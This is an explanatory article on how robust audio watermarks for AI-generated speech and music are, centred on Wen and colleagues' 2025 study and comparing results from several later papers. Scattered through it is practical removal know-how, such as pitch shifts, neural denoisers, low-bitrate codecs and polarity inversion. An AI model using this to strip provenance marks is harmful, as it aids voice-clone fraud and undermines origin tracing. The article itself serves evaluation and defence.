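# How easily can audio watermarks on AI-generated sound be removed? The 2025 study by Wen and colleagues

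## What is an audio watermark, and when does it count as removed?

Audio watermarking hides an inaudible signal in a recording for matching software to detect. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine watermarking schemes against 22 kinds of distortion. Each scheme survived some kinds, but none survived all 22.

"SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge, a paper that organizes and tests a field's existing work. The researchers, at the University of Hawaii at Manoa and Michigan State University, wanted to check robustness claims that inventors had often tested in isolation, against a short list of attacks. Their own list has 109 settings, covering ordinary edits such as noise, compression and cropping, playing the sound aloud and re-recording it, and resynthesis, in which a model generates the audio anew. The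 study's project page presents the list with sound samples.

### Why people mark AI audio

Synthetic voices can now pass for real ones. A classifier can be trained to tell the two apart, but it becomes less accurate as the fakes improve. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested such a classifier in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*. They used Voicebox, a speech generator that can fill in missing stretches of a real recording. The classifier had to distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech that had only been passed through a vocoder, the component that turns a speech model's output into sound. It was right 91% of the time when Voicebox had filled in 90% of the recording, but only 70% when it had filled in 30%. A watermark detector made no errors on the same task, because it responds to a signal deliberately added to the audio.

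Who adds the mark depends on the use. A company that sells synthetic speech can mark everything its generator produces. A platform that hosts real people's recordings can mark those instead. In *Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed their scheme so that a voice clone trained on marked recordings would also carry the mark, revealing where the voice came from. Music owners use watermarks to trace and prove rights in a recording.

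Signed metadata, a cryptographically signed record of origin attached to the file but separate from the sound, is simpler than a watermark and can hold far more information. C2PA, a widely used standard for such records, ties the record to the file's exact bytes, and Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) note in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that re-encoding or a platform's upload process strips or invalidates it. A watermark is part of the sound itself, so it can survive these changes to the file. It can also carry a short key that a platform uses to look up the full record when the metadata has been stripped. EU law now requires providers of AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way but doesn't specify a method.

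### How a scheme writes and reads a mark

Wen and colleagues write the embedding step as

E(x, w) = x_w

where x is the original audio, w is the payload and x_w is the marked audio, which should sound just like x. The payload is the string of bits that the watermark carries, such as an identifier for the generator. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different payloads, enough to tell apart the versions of a model or the customers of a small service.

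The extractor runs on a later copy of the audio, which may have been edited any number of times. Some extractors do only presence detection, meaning they report whether the recording carries a watermark. Others return a string of bits, w′, which the verifier compares with the expected string, w. Many schemes do both, and the three below do so in different ways.

AudioSeal, built by San Roman and colleagues at Meta, works directly on the waveform, the series of samples that make up digital sound (16,000 a second here). It is what *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) calls a post-hoc method, meaning that it marks finished audio and doesn't change the generator. A neural network takes in the waveform s and produces a much quieter waveform δ of the same length, which is added to s to give the marked audio, s + δ. Training penalizes the network wherever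 δ is loud relative to the speech in the same frequency band at the same moment, so the mark ends up where speech carries most of its energy. This makes the mark harder to hear, because people tend to miss a quiet sound underneath a louder one at a similar pitch.

A second network reads the watermark, giving 17 numbers for every audio sample, one score for the watermark's presence and one for each of 16 payload bits. The software averages the presence score over the clip and flags the clip if the average passes a threshold, 0.5 by default. It then averages each bit's scores over the samples scored as watermarked to get the payload.

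*WavMark* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from a spectrogram, a map of the frequencies in a sound over time. It processes one second of audio at a time, expanding a 32-bit message to the shape of the spectrogram and feeding both into an invertible neural network, one whose every step can be reversed. The network embeds the message when run forwards and recovers it when run backwards with the same weights. In the released software, only 16 of the 32 bits are payload. The other 16 form a fixed pattern that shows a mark is present, according to WavMark's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

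WavMark repeats the same message throughout the recording. To find where each copy starts, the extractor slides a one-second window along the audio in steps of 0.05 seconds, tries to decode at each step, and checks for the pattern. Chen and colleagues found almost no bit errors when the window missed the true position by less than 0.1 seconds, but close to random output when it missed by 0.35 seconds. Engineers call this kind of failure desynchronisation, in which a shift in timing or pitch makes the detector look for the mark in the wrong place.

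Timbre, the scheme by Liu and colleagues, avoids the search by repeating its full 10-bit payload in every time slice, each about a twentieth of a second long. It writes the payload into the magnitude part of the spectrogram, which records how strong each frequency is. To read the mark, the software extracts features from every slice, averages them over the whole clip and decodes once. Cutting away half the recording leaves fewer slices to average, but each remaining slice still carries the full payload.

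Robustness, a watermark's ability to remain readable after the audio has changed, comes largely from training. All three teams train the embedding and reading steps together, with a simulated distortion between them that is removed once training ends. If added noise garbles the bits, the training error rises, and the next weight update shifts the mark towards features of the sound that noise doesn't affect. Chen and colleagues simulate ten distortions, including MP3 compression, echo and speed changes of 10%, and apply the most damaging ones more often. Timbre's simulator imitates how voice-cloning software processes its training data by evening out the volume, reducing the sound to a coarser spectrogram and rebuilding a waveform from that.

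A watermarking system can be trained to withstand only the distortions in its simulator and others that resemble them. San Roman and colleagues trained AudioSeal against a filter that removes everything below 500 Hz, then tested it with the cut-off at 1,500 Hz. Accuracy at detecting whether a watermark was present dropped to 61%, where guessing would give 50%. But the filter also badly damaged the speech, whose score on PESQ, a standard quality measure on which anything above 4 is good, fell to 1.85. An attacker gains little by removing a watermark if doing so ruins the recording, and Wen and colleagues' definition of removal takes this into account.

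### What counts as removal

Wen and colleagues count a watermark as removed when the payload can no longer be read and the audio is still good. Without the second condition, removal would be trivial, because replacing the audio with silence removes any watermark.

Whether altered audio is "still good" depends on its fidelity, meaning how close it sounds to the original. The study estimates fidelity with PESQ and ViSQOL, programs that compare a recording with a clean reference and predict how human listeners would rate it. ViSQOL's scale runs from 1 to 5, and the study sets a minimum of 4 for high quality and 3 for moderate quality. Which minimum matters depends on the attacker's purpose, because a forged phone call can deceive at a quality that would make a pirated song worthless.

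Both scores approximate human judgments of sound quality, and PESQ is dated. The International Telecommunication Union withdrew it in January 2024 in favour of a newer standard, and Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that it was designed for telephone speech and does not apply to music. Researchers still use it to compare their results with older papers. The study's minimum ViSQOL scores are the better guide because it tests singing as well as speech.

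The study measures whether a watermark is still readable by its bit recovery accuracy, the share of payload bits that the extractor reads back correctly. If it reads 12 of 16 bits correctly, the accuracy is 75%. (Some papers instead give the bit error rate, which is 100% minus the accuracy.) Random guessing gets about half the bits right, so an accuracy of 50% means that nothing of the payload is left. In the study, a scheme withstands a distortion if its accuracy stays above 80% and fails if it drops below.

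How much is 80% worth? Take a clip with no watermark and suppose that the extractor returns 16 random bits. Eighty per cent of 16 is 12.8, so a pass takes at least 13 matches. The chance of k or more matches among n fair random bits is the sum of C(n, i) / 2ⁿ for i from k to n, where C(n, i) counts the ways to choose which i bits match. For 16 bits:

(560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 = 697 / 65,536 ≈ 1.1%

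So an accuracy of 80% on a single clip is weak evidence of a watermark, and 50% is no evidence at all. A platform that checked a million unmarked clips a day against one expected payload would wrongly match more than 10,000 of them at the 80% threshold. The chance of a false match is almost the same for Timbre's shorter payload of 10 bits. Scoring above 80% there requires at least 9 correct bits, and the probability of that by chance is 11 in 1,024, or about 1.1%.

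The same percentage of matching bits is stronger evidence of a watermark when the payload is longer. *VideoMarkBench* (2025), a test of video watermarks, calculates that keeping false matches below 1 in 10,000 requires 27 matching bits out of 32 (84%), but only 67 out of 96 (70%). With 16 bits, even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries, so Kazempourradi and colleagues found that no number of matching bits could meet their target false-match rate of one in a million for AudioSeal or WavMark.

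These sums also assume that the bits decoded from unmarked audio behave like fair coin flips, which isn't always true. San Roman and colleagues ran WavMark's extractor on 10,000 genuine speech samples and found raw bit scores centred on 0.38 instead of 0.5, so the bits leaned clearly towards zero. A payload of mostly zeros would therefore match unmarked speech more often than the formula predicts. WavMark's PyPI page puts the chance of mistaking unmarked audio for marked at 1 in 65,536, which also assumes fair coin flips and only one decoding attempt. Decoding a ten-second clip at steps of 0.05 seconds allows 181 attempts, which could raise the chance to nearly 0.3%.

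The study mostly avoids this problem because it applies its pass mark to averages over many clips. For 16 random bits, accuracy on one clip has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. The average over 100 clips has a standard deviation of 1.25 points, so chance alone would leave it within a few points of 50%. An average of 80% shows that much of the payload got through.

An average bit accuracy of 80% doesn't show that anyone could read the payload exactly. It could mean that 60% of clips decode perfectly and the rest decode no better than chance. It could also mean that every bit of every clip has an 80% chance of being right, in which case all 16 bits are correct on only about 3% of clips. Either could be good enough for a service that wants to know whether a clip is synthetic, but a service that has to name the customer who made it would much prefer the first.

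The pass mark also doesn't cover presence detection. AudioSeal scores presence separately from its 16-bit payload, so a clip can lose the payload and still register as watermarked. Studies of presence detection set their thresholds differently. For each scheme, *AudioMarkBench* (2024) uses the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms and misses each under 1% on undistorted audio. Kazempourradi and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8 for AudioSeal, which looks like Wen and colleagues' pass mark but applies to the share of a clip's frames that the detector classifies as watermarked.

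## Which watermarks survived which distortions?

Wen and colleagues surveyed 22 watermarking schemes and tested nine that have public code. Five of these use neural networks (AudioSeal, WavMark, Timbre, SilentCipher and RobustDNN), and the other four use hand-designed signal-processing rules (audiowmark, Norm-space, Patchwork and FSVC).

The researchers watermarked 2,000 clips from LJSpeech, in which one speaker reads from books, and 2,000 clips of singing from M4Singer. They also tested three of the distortions on other voices, using 200 clips from the audiobook collection LibriSpeech, and got similar results. Before any distortion, all nine schemes worked well on speech, but Timbre recovered only 65% of its bits on singing, below the study's pass mark of 80%. Its inventors had trained it only on speech.

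The 22 kinds of distortion are 12 edits to the signal, two kinds of re-recording and eight models that resynthesize speech. Most come in several strengths, which makes 109 settings in total. For each signal edit, a scheme gets two verdicts, one at the high-quality minimum and one at the moderate minimum.

The simulated attacker doesn't know how the watermarking scheme works and can't run its embedder or extractor. They have some marked recordings, sometimes a few unmarked ones, and ordinary audio tools. They can also train speech models, and Wen and colleagues trained 35 for the purpose. An attacker who could query the extractor would know when the mark was gone, so the results probably understate what such an attacker could do.

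The table gives bit recovery accuracy on LJSpeech for the three schemes described earlier, as reported on the study's project page. Guessing would achieve about 50%.

| Distortion | AudioSeal | WavMark | Timbre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch raised by a semitone | 61.0% | 50.2% | 6.4% |
| Time stretch, 0.9× | 50.5% | 100% | 100% |
| A quarter of the clip cut | 59.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Noise 20 dB below the speech | 97.7% | 51.5% | 99.9% |
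| MP3 at 16 kbps | 99.6% | 61.3% | 100% |
| Everything above 2,000 Hz filtered out | 100% | 50.3% | 84.4% |
| Simulated room echo | 55.9% | 86.9% | 97.7% |
| Re-recorded at 0.5 m | 63.8% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Re-recorded at 5 m | 55.0% | 43.8% | 64.0% |
| Voice conversion (range over models) | 53.6–59.6% | 49.7–51.3% | 48.5–65.3% |
| Text-to-speech fine-tuned on marked speech (range) | not tested | 49.6–83.5% | 91.4–100% |

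### Edits to the signal

Many signal edits damage a watermark in place. Noise masks it. MP3 compression discards faint detail that listeners barely notice, which is where a watermark tends to be. A filter removes a band of frequencies, along with any part of the watermark in it.

All nine schemes passed when the researchers added background noise 20 dB quieter than the speech, though audiowmark barely did, at 80.2%. Eight passed when a filter removed everything below 500 Hz. Removing the high frequencies did more harm, and Wen and colleagues conclude that many marks depend heavily on them. When everything above 2,000 Hz was removed, WavMark and audiowmark did no better than guessing, while AudioSeal still read every bit correctly.

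AudioSeal and WavMark have nearly opposite weaknesses. With a steady hiss 20 dB below the speech, AudioSeal recovered 97.7% of its bits and WavMark 51%. Under heavy MP3 compression, AudioSeal recovered 99.6% and WavMark 61%. Wen and colleagues credit AudioSeal's training, which included this kind of damage, and say WavMark was trained only against subtle distortions. But when they stretched the clips in time by a factor of 0.9 without changing the pitch, WavMark recovered every bit and AudioSeal about half. When they cut out a quarter of the clip, WavMark recovered 99% and AudioSeal 59%.

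Stretching or cutting a recording causes desynchronisation. Gan, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SyncGuard* that such edits can defeat the extractor just by moving the watermark, without erasing it. Suppose a scheme writes one bit in each tenth of a second, and someone slows the recording to last 10% longer. Each bit now takes 0.11 seconds. By the end of the first second, the extractor is almost a bit ahead of the sound, and from then on it reads the wrong bits even though all of them are still there.

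WavMark and Timbre avoid this problem by repeating the watermark. After a cut or a stretch, WavMark's extractor searches for the new position of each copy. Timbre's slices each hold the full payload, so it doesn't matter much which ones an edit drops, moves or duplicates. Timbre still scored 99% after 95% of each clip was cut away. WavMark scored 84% with three-quarters of the clip gone, but only 56% with 90% gone. A WavMark copy takes one second and LJSpeech clips last at most about ten seconds, so a 90% cut often left no complete copy.

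AudioSeal's trouble with cuts is harder to explain, since it also reads bits from every moment of the clip and averages them. According to the project page, its accuracy was 59% whether the cut removed a quarter, half or three-quarters of the recording. If missing material were the cause, bigger cuts should have done more harm. In *CRAW*, Chernin and Fetaya (2026) later tested AudioSeal with cuts in different places, using F1, a detection score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed marks and false alarms. Removing 95% of a clip from the front lowered AudioSeal's score to 0.10, but removing as much from the middle or the end left it at 0.995. The position of the cut therefore seems to matter far more than its size. The two studies disagree about time stretching. AudioSeal still scored 0.98 in *CRAW*, and its failure in the earlier test may be partly due to the set-up.

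None of the nine schemes survived a pitch shift. Raising the pitch by one semitone multiplies every frequency by 2^(1/12), or about 1.06, so the part of a watermark at 2,000 Hz moves to about 2,119 Hz. Timbre uses frequency bands about 21.5 Hz apart, so that part lands between five and six bands from where the extractor reads it. Repeating the payload over time doesn't help, because every copy moves by the same amount. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* describes an older technique, block repetition, that copies the mark across frequencies as well as over time.

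After the pitch shift, seven of the nine schemes scored between 50% and 61%, and RobustDNN scored 64%. Timbre scored 6%, far below chance, so its extractor must have been making a systematic error. A verifier who understood the error might in principle correct for it, but one who simply compared bits would reject the clip.

Apart from pitch shifts, Timbre withstood nearly every signal edit on speech, and the study's summary lists only noise at the moderate-quality limit as a weakness. Timbre ranks lower on singing, where it scored 65% before any edits and most edits reduced that further. FSVC's results also depended on the material. After MP3 compression at 16 kbps, it scored 99% on speech and 50% on singing, while AudioSeal scored nearly 100% on both.

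### Playing the sound aloud and recording it again

When audio is re-recorded, the loudspeaker and microphone each favour some frequencies over others, the room adds reflections, and the microphone picks up background sound. The reflections and background sound do more damage as the microphone moves away from the loudspeaker, because the direct sound weakens.

Wen and colleagues played five marked clips per scheme through a laptop's speaker and recorded them with the same laptop model's microphone at 0.5, 2.5 and 5 metres. At 0.5 metres, only Timbre (100% of bits correct) and WavMark (97.5%) held up well, followed by Patchwork at 77.5%. At 2.5 metres, Timbre still passed with 88%, but WavMark dropped to 56%. At 5 metres, they scored 64% and 44%. With five clips, Timbre's 64% is 32 correct bits out of 50, and guessing would do at least that well about 3% of the time. A trace of the mark may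 remain at that distance, but not a usable payload.

Using a different microphone or loudspeaker at half a metre made little difference to Timbre or WavMark. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison reveals little about most of the other schemes, because those schemes already performed close to chance on the laptop.

The room's acoustics alone may explain AudioSeal's failure. One of the signal edits adds a room's echo digitally, without a loudspeaker, and it reduced AudioSeal to 56% while WavMark and Timbre passed. AudioSeal's separate presence score failed along with the payload, with an average detection probability below 0.1% at half a metre. WavMark's detection probability fell from 100% at half a metre to zero at 2.5 metres.

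### Generating the speech again

Voice conversion re-creates the words of a recording in another voice, or in a clean version of the same voice. The model reduces the recording to a description of what was said and how, then generates a new waveform from that description. A watermark is a faint pattern that belongs to neither the words nor the voice, so it has no obvious place in the description and tends to disappear.

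The researchers tested eight of the schemes against up to five voice-conversion models, and none passed with any model. Most results were within a few points of 50%, and the best was Timbre's 65% with one model. The converted speech was often good enough to meet the study's definition of a successful removal. By average ViSQOL score, one model met the minimum for high quality, three met only the minimum for moderate quality, and one met neither.

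Wen and colleagues first gave a ready-made text-to-speech model a marked clip as a sample of the voice to imitate. Payload accuracy fell to around 50% for every scheme they tested. They then fine-tuned two other models on marked speech, as someone cloning a particular person's voice might, and had them speak new sentences. Timbre's payload survived with 91% to 100% accuracy in all six set-ups, and *SoK* reports that no other scheme survived.

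The results differ because voice conversion and fine-tuning use the marked audio differently. A voice conversion model takes it as input and doesn't need to preserve anything beyond the words and manner of speaking. Fine-tuning adjusts a model until its output resembles the marked recordings. The words change between recordings, but Timbre's pattern is the same in every slice of every recording with the same payload. The model therefore learns the pattern as it would a permanent feature of the speaker's voice, because reproducing it makes the output match the recordings a little better.

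Liu and colleagues had found the same thing when they introduced Timbre. They recovered over 99% of the bits from voice clones trained on marked speech, compared with 48% to 57% from clones trained on clean speech. Accuracy was 66% when a quarter of the training recordings were marked and 96% when three-quarters were. The mark also has to survive the coarser spectrogram that many text-to-speech models learn from. When Timbre was trained without simulated voice cloning, accuracy was only 61% to 69% with two common models, but 100% with a third that generates sound directly from text.

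WavMark's results fit this account. Many text-to-speech systems pair a vocoder with an acoustic model, which turns text into a spectrogram. The project page appears to show WavMark near 50% when the researchers fine-tuned only the acoustic model, but at 79% and 84% when they fine-tuned the vocoder too. The 84% result is above the pass mark, although the paper's summary lists WavMark as failing. The vocoder may have learned to add a pattern that the spectrogram had lost.

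In *LambdaMark*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of inheritance radioactivity and present a scheme designed to produce it. LambdaMark converts speech into a neural network's internal representation, shifts every time step in a direction set only by the payload, and regenerates the audio from the result. Because all recordings with the same payload are shifted in the same direction, that shift is present in every example when a model is fine-tuned on them. Li and colleagues detected the mark in the output of three audio generators after fine-tuning.

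However, a generator trained on watermarked audio doesn't always reproduce the watermark. Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models*, fine-tuned a music generator on clips marked with AudioSeal and couldn't tell its output from that of a generator trained on clean clips. They suspect that the generator's tokenizer, which compresses audio into discrete codes before training, strips out the mark. AudioSeal also produces a different waveform for each clip, which leaves less of a common pattern to learn. Simple tones that the researchers added to the training clips did show up in the generator's output. Applying AudioSeal several times to each clip also made its mark easier to detect, but easier to hear too.

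An inherited watermark can help someone prove that a cloner used their recordings, but it can also end up on speech that nobody deliberately marked. In a reverse test on the project page, which aimed to add a watermark through voice conversion, one fine-tuned model's output carried Timbre's payload with 100% accuracy.

### Are watermarks reliable?

Wen and colleagues ask this question about watermarks used to protect intellectual property, and write that their findings "suggest a negative answer". They give two reasons: designers can't prepare for every attack, particularly as new generative models keep appearing, and nobody can replace a watermark in a recording that is already in circulation. The watermark in a song released today therefore has to withstand tools that don't exist yet.

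Wen and colleagues propose three remedies, the first of which is to train against a wider range of distortions. Later work supports this. Gan and colleagues built SyncGuard with the same repeat-and-average design as Timbre but included pitch changes in its training. It recovered more than 99.8% of its bits after pitch changes of 10%, which is more than the semitone that defeated all nine schemes. When they left pitch changes out of the training, accuracy fell to about 60%. Timbre's weakness to pitch changes therefore seems to come from its training, not its basic design.

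Chernin and Fetaya tried the same remedy against neural codecs, learned compressors that reduce audio to compact codes and regenerate the sound from them. They retrained Timbre's design with one such codec among the simulated distortions. Its detection score against that codec rose from 0.03 to 0.99, and its scores against two codecs not used in the training rose from 0.08 to 0.99 and from 0.03 to 0.90. But the sound quality of the marked speech, measured by PESQ, fell from 4.02 to 3.06, a difference listeners would probably notice.

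Three further changes recovered most of that quality. The extractor learned to give some slices more weight than others, the embedder left the mark out of the places where it most hurt the sound, and each payload bit was embedded three times. PESQ returned to 4.0, and the score against the hardest codec was 0.84. Chernin and Fetaya didn't test pitch shifts, and Gan and colleagues didn't test neural codecs. Neither team tested voice conversion, which no scheme in the 2025 study withstood.

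The second remedy is a content-adaptive mark, which changes with the recording so that an attacker can't use one removal method on everything. The case for this is weaker. AudioSeal already adapts its mark to each clip, and it failed under pitch shifts, re-recording and voice conversion, as most of the others did. A common way to adapt a mark is to hide it beneath the louder parts of a recording, but Li and colleagues argue that this makes its location predictable enough for an attacker's model to learn. Adaptation could also interfere with inheritance, which seems to depend on the mark staying the same across recordings.

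The third remedy is a patchable watermark, with a flexible base that its owner could update as people find weaknesses, without re-encoding the original audio. Wen and colleagues don't describe how this would work, and it's hard to see how an update could reach copies people have already downloaded. Updating the extractor is more practical. WavMark's extractor already tries many starting points, and a new one could also try many pitch corrections, though each extra attempt would raise the risk of finding a watermark in audio that never had one.

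## Is "easily removed" a fair summary?

Watermarks often survived the study's edits, whereas "easily removed" suggests that almost any edit will do. The project page for *SoK* gives 233 scores for the nine schemes on speech, at 26 settings of the 12 signal edits. About half (120) are above the 80% pass mark. Timbre passed at 24 of the 26 settings and SilentCipher at only five. These shares aren't survival rates for everyday use, because the settings aren't weighted by how often people make such edits.

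"Easily removed" is a fairer summary if the attacker knows which edit to choose. A pitch shift of one semitone defeated all nine schemes, so the attacker would not need to identify the scheme or try one edit after another. Ordinary audio software can make that shift in seconds.

Wen and colleagues go further on the project page and describe eight new attacks as "highly effective against all watermarks". If they mean their eight resynthesis models, the claim is too strong, because Timbre's payload survived fine-tuning on two of them.

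### A lost payload is not always a lost watermark

The signal-edit results measure only whether the payload can be recovered, but labelling AI audio only requires detecting that a watermark is present. Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) measured the two separately in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*. After a filter removed everything above 750 Hz, AudioSeal's extractor recovered all 16 payload bits from only 3% of marked clips, but its detector still flagged 99.5% of them, so the watermark still worked for labelling.

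Pitch shifts, however, also defeat presence detection, at least for the three schemes described earlier. In *Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow*, O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025) shifted the pitch of watermarked speech by random amounts of up to a semitone. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they detected Timbre in 17% of clips, AudioSeal in 4% and WavMark in none.

Timbre's 6.37% bit accuracy after a pitch shift is a different kind of failure, because flipping every bit would give an accuracy of 93.6%. If the errors are independent, the information left in each bit is

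1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.66, with p = 0.0637

so about 6.6 of Timbre's 10 bits' worth of information remained. This assumes that the payload varied between clips. If every clip carried the same payload, an extractor stuck on one wrong answer would score just as badly with no information left. The effect also didn't carry over to singing, where Timbre scored 50.3% after the same shift.

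Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, found a similar failure in AudioSeal. They inverted the polarity of marked audio by multiplying every sample by −1. A listener can't normally hear the difference, but AudioSeal's bit accuracy fell to 18%, and it didn't recover the full payload from any clip. AudioSeal adds its mark to the waveform, so inverting the audio also inverts the mark, and the extractor probably reads most bits as their opposites. A verifier who expected this could invert the clip again and retry.

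Özer and colleagues also measured how often the whole payload was recovered. After they added reverberation, AudioSeal kept 87% of its bits, which would pass in the earlier study, but it returned the complete payload from only 22% of clips.

### Weak points in the study's evidence

On singing, Timbre was already below the pass mark before any edit, so some of the study's failures aren't removals. Özer and colleagues tested Timbre on a collection that included opera and unaccompanied singing. Timbre read essentially every bit on unaltered audio, and 93% on music after edits that listeners could hear but found acceptable. This version, too, was trained only on speech, so the training data can't fully explain the failures on singing in the study by Wen and colleagues. Something in the set-up, such as the sample rate, may have contributed.

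The re-recording tests used five clips per scheme. That is enough to show that a payload has been destroyed, but not to distinguish between schemes that score near the 80% pass mark. Patchwork, for example, was two bits short of it at half a metre.

The paper's summary nevertheless lists Patchwork as passing at that distance, and two other verdicts also seem to contradict the project page. Under simulated room echo, audiowmark scores 71% and FSVC 92% on the page, but the paper lists audiowmark as passing and FSVC as failing. These two results may not be contradictions, because the page shows only one strength of echo, while the paper's verdicts are based on each signal edit at its quality limits. That can't explain the Patchwork result, because the re-recording tests have no such limits.

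The paper also reports speaker similarities of 1.10 and 1.13. Researchers usually calculate speaker similarity as the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers that describe the voices. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the figures are either mistakes or on a different scale. They don't affect the bit accuracies, but they make it harder to judge how well resynthesis preserved the voice.

Sound quality matters more, because removal only counts if the audio still sounds good. Much of the resynthesised speech scored poorly on PESQ, between 1.07 and 2.33. But PESQ compares two recordings moment by moment, and O'Reilly and colleagues point out that it matches human judgment badly when an edit changes the timing. Clear speech from a voice conversion model can score very low because its timing is slightly different. The study's ViSQOL scores were more favourable for several of the models, but without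 a listening test, it's hard to say how many of these conversions would satisfy an attacker.

Text-to-speech raises a different problem. A model that imitates a watermarked voice makes a new recording without the watermark and leaves the original unchanged. This is a failure for a singer who wants to trace clones of their voice. It matters less for labelling AI audio, since the company running the new generator could watermark the new recording.

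Nor did Wen and colleagues test closed systems such as Google's SynthID, which could be better or worse than these nine.

### What other teams measured

O'Reilly and colleagues tested AudioSeal, WavMark, Timbre and two schemes that weren't in the 2025 study, MaskMark and Collaborative. They applied 28 alterations to 200 five-second clips of professionally recorded speech and measured how well the detectors could tell whether a clip was watermarked. For each alteration, they reset the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked clips. This favours the watermarks, because a real service has to choose its threshold without knowing how a clip has been altered.

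Özer and colleagues tested AudioSeal, WavMark, Timbre and SilentCipher on speech, music and environmental sounds. They measured payload recovery after 20 kinds of edit. Five expert listeners helped them divide the settings into a loose group, with almost inaudible changes, and a strict group, with audible but acceptable ones.

The table shows AudioSeal's results, using the strict group for Özer and colleagues. The first two score columns show bit accuracy, and the last shows the share of marked clips detected. Guessing would detect 1%.

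| Alteration | Wen and colleagues (bits) | Özer and colleagues (bits) | O'Reilly and colleagues (clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hiss | 97.7% | at least 99% | 100% |
| Room echo | 55.9% | 87% | 96% |
| Time stretch | 50.5% | 97% | 35% |
| Pitch shift | 61.0% | not tested | 4% |
| EnCodec, a neural codec | not tested | 96% | 100% |
| DAC, a neural codec | not tested | 52% | 100% |
| Four low-bitrate speech codecs | not tested | not tested | 0–1% |

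All three teams found that AudioSeal withstands hiss, and the two that tested pitch shifts found that it does not withstand them. The three teams also broadly agree about the other schemes. Timbre had the highest average bit accuracy in Özer and colleagues' test and the highest bit accuracy on most signal edits in the 2025 study. With noise 20 dB below the speech, O'Reilly and colleagues detected WavMark in only 4% of clips, which fits Wen and colleagues' finding that its payload could be read no better than chance.

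The two studies disagree most clearly about room echo. AudioSeal failed under the echo that Wen and colleagues simulated, but Brulec and colleagues found that it kept its full payload in 99.8% of clips after an echo. The echo in Wen and colleagues' test may have been unusually harsh for AudioSeal, so the failure shouldn't be generalized to all rooms.

The time-stretch results are harder to reconcile. Özer and colleagues stretched their strict-group clips by more than 5%, and AudioSeal still read 97% of its bits. O'Reilly and colleagues stretched theirs by at most 5%, and most clips lost the mark. The strength of the edit therefore can't explain the gap. Different stretching software could explain it, or a difference between AudioSeal's payload and presence scores.

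Özer and colleagues also shifted the audio by a tenth of a second or less. AudioSeal then read 60% to 62% of its bits, and smaller shifts did no less harm. Its extractor seems to depend on where the clip starts, which may explain why AudioSeal scored 59% in the 2025 study whether the researchers cut a quarter or three-quarters of the clip. This fits Chernin and Fetaya's finding that only cuts at the front hurt AudioSeal, since their detection score also relies on payload bits. O'Reilly and colleagues found that phase shifts had almost no effect on detecting whether the watermark was present, so a small shift may destroy AudioSeal's payload without hiding the watermark.

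An audio watermark can survive pitch shifts, although all nine schemes failed under them. O'Reilly and colleagues detected one called MaskMark in every clip after changes of pitch, speed or duration. MaskMark alters the strength of each frequency in the spectrogram, much as Timbre does, but its detector analyzes a wider area at once.

MaskMark did badly against neural codecs, which the 2025 study left out. After running clips through the four lowest-bitrate speech codecs, O'Reilly and colleagues detected AudioSeal, WavMark, Timbre and MaskMark in at most 7% of them. The speech still sounded good by an automatic estimate of listener ratings (4.6 to 4.8 out of 5), and speech recognition software transcribed it with about 1% more character errors. O'Reilly and colleagues describe detection as near zero for every scheme, but this is a slight exaggeration, because they still detected Collaborative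 in 37% to 44% of clips with three of these codecs.

Neural denoisers, which clean up noisy recordings, worked against all five watermarks. Even in the mildest test, where the researchers added noise 20 dB below the speech and then denoised it, they detected each watermark in at most 4% of clips. The attack used an off-the-shelf model and no knowledge of the watermark, so "easily removed" is fair here. *SweepMark* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates of 92% and 96% on two speech datasets for a purpose-built removal tool, and *CochlearMark* (Liu, Nikolic and Cernak, 2026) found that another such tool removed all five watermarks tested.

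Watermarks survive better when nobody is trying to remove them. O'Reilly and colleagues detected AudioSeal, WavMark, Timbre and MaskMark in every clip after ordinary MP3 or Opus compression. They stress that imperfect watermarks can still help to detect and deter misuse, but they worry that platforms may adopt low-bitrate neural codecs to save bandwidth and accidentally erase the watermarks.

Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VoxWatermark*, instead tested whether one general detector can recognise watermarks without each scheme's own software. They built a collection covering ten schemes and 25 languages, trained two detectors on six of the schemes, and tested them on three others, including WavMark. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random marked clip above a random unmarked one, where chance is 50%. The better detector scored about 63%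 on unaltered clips, and after ordinary edits both scored between 51% and 54%.

These numbers suggest that a platform can't yet rely on one detector for every company's watermark. They don't show that the edits removed the marks, because WavMark's own extractor might still have read them. The results on unfamiliar schemes don't apply to AudioSeal, which was one of the six schemes used in training.

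### Writing the mark inside a codec

Neural codecs tend to damage watermarks because, as Özer and colleagues put it, watermarking adds information that listeners can't hear, while a codec saves space by discarding such information. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) notes that most neural watermarking schemes still embed their marks in the waveform or spectrogram, where a codec can destroy them.

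One possible repair is to write the mark into the part of the signal that a codec keeps. A codec's encoder turns the waveform into a grid of numbers, its internal representation. A quantizer then replaces these numbers with the closest entries from one or more fixed lists, called codebooks, and a decoder generates a new waveform from the result. DeltaMark, the scheme by Brulec and colleagues, borrows the encoder and decoder of EnCodec and adds the mark between them:

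x_w = D(E(x) + Δz)

Here E is the encoder, D is the decoder and Δz is a small shift in the grid, which has 128 channels and 225 time steps for a three-second clip. A network calculates Δz from the 16-bit payload alone, so the same payload produces the same shift in every recording. The embedding does not use the quantizer. A separate network reads the payload from the finished waveform.

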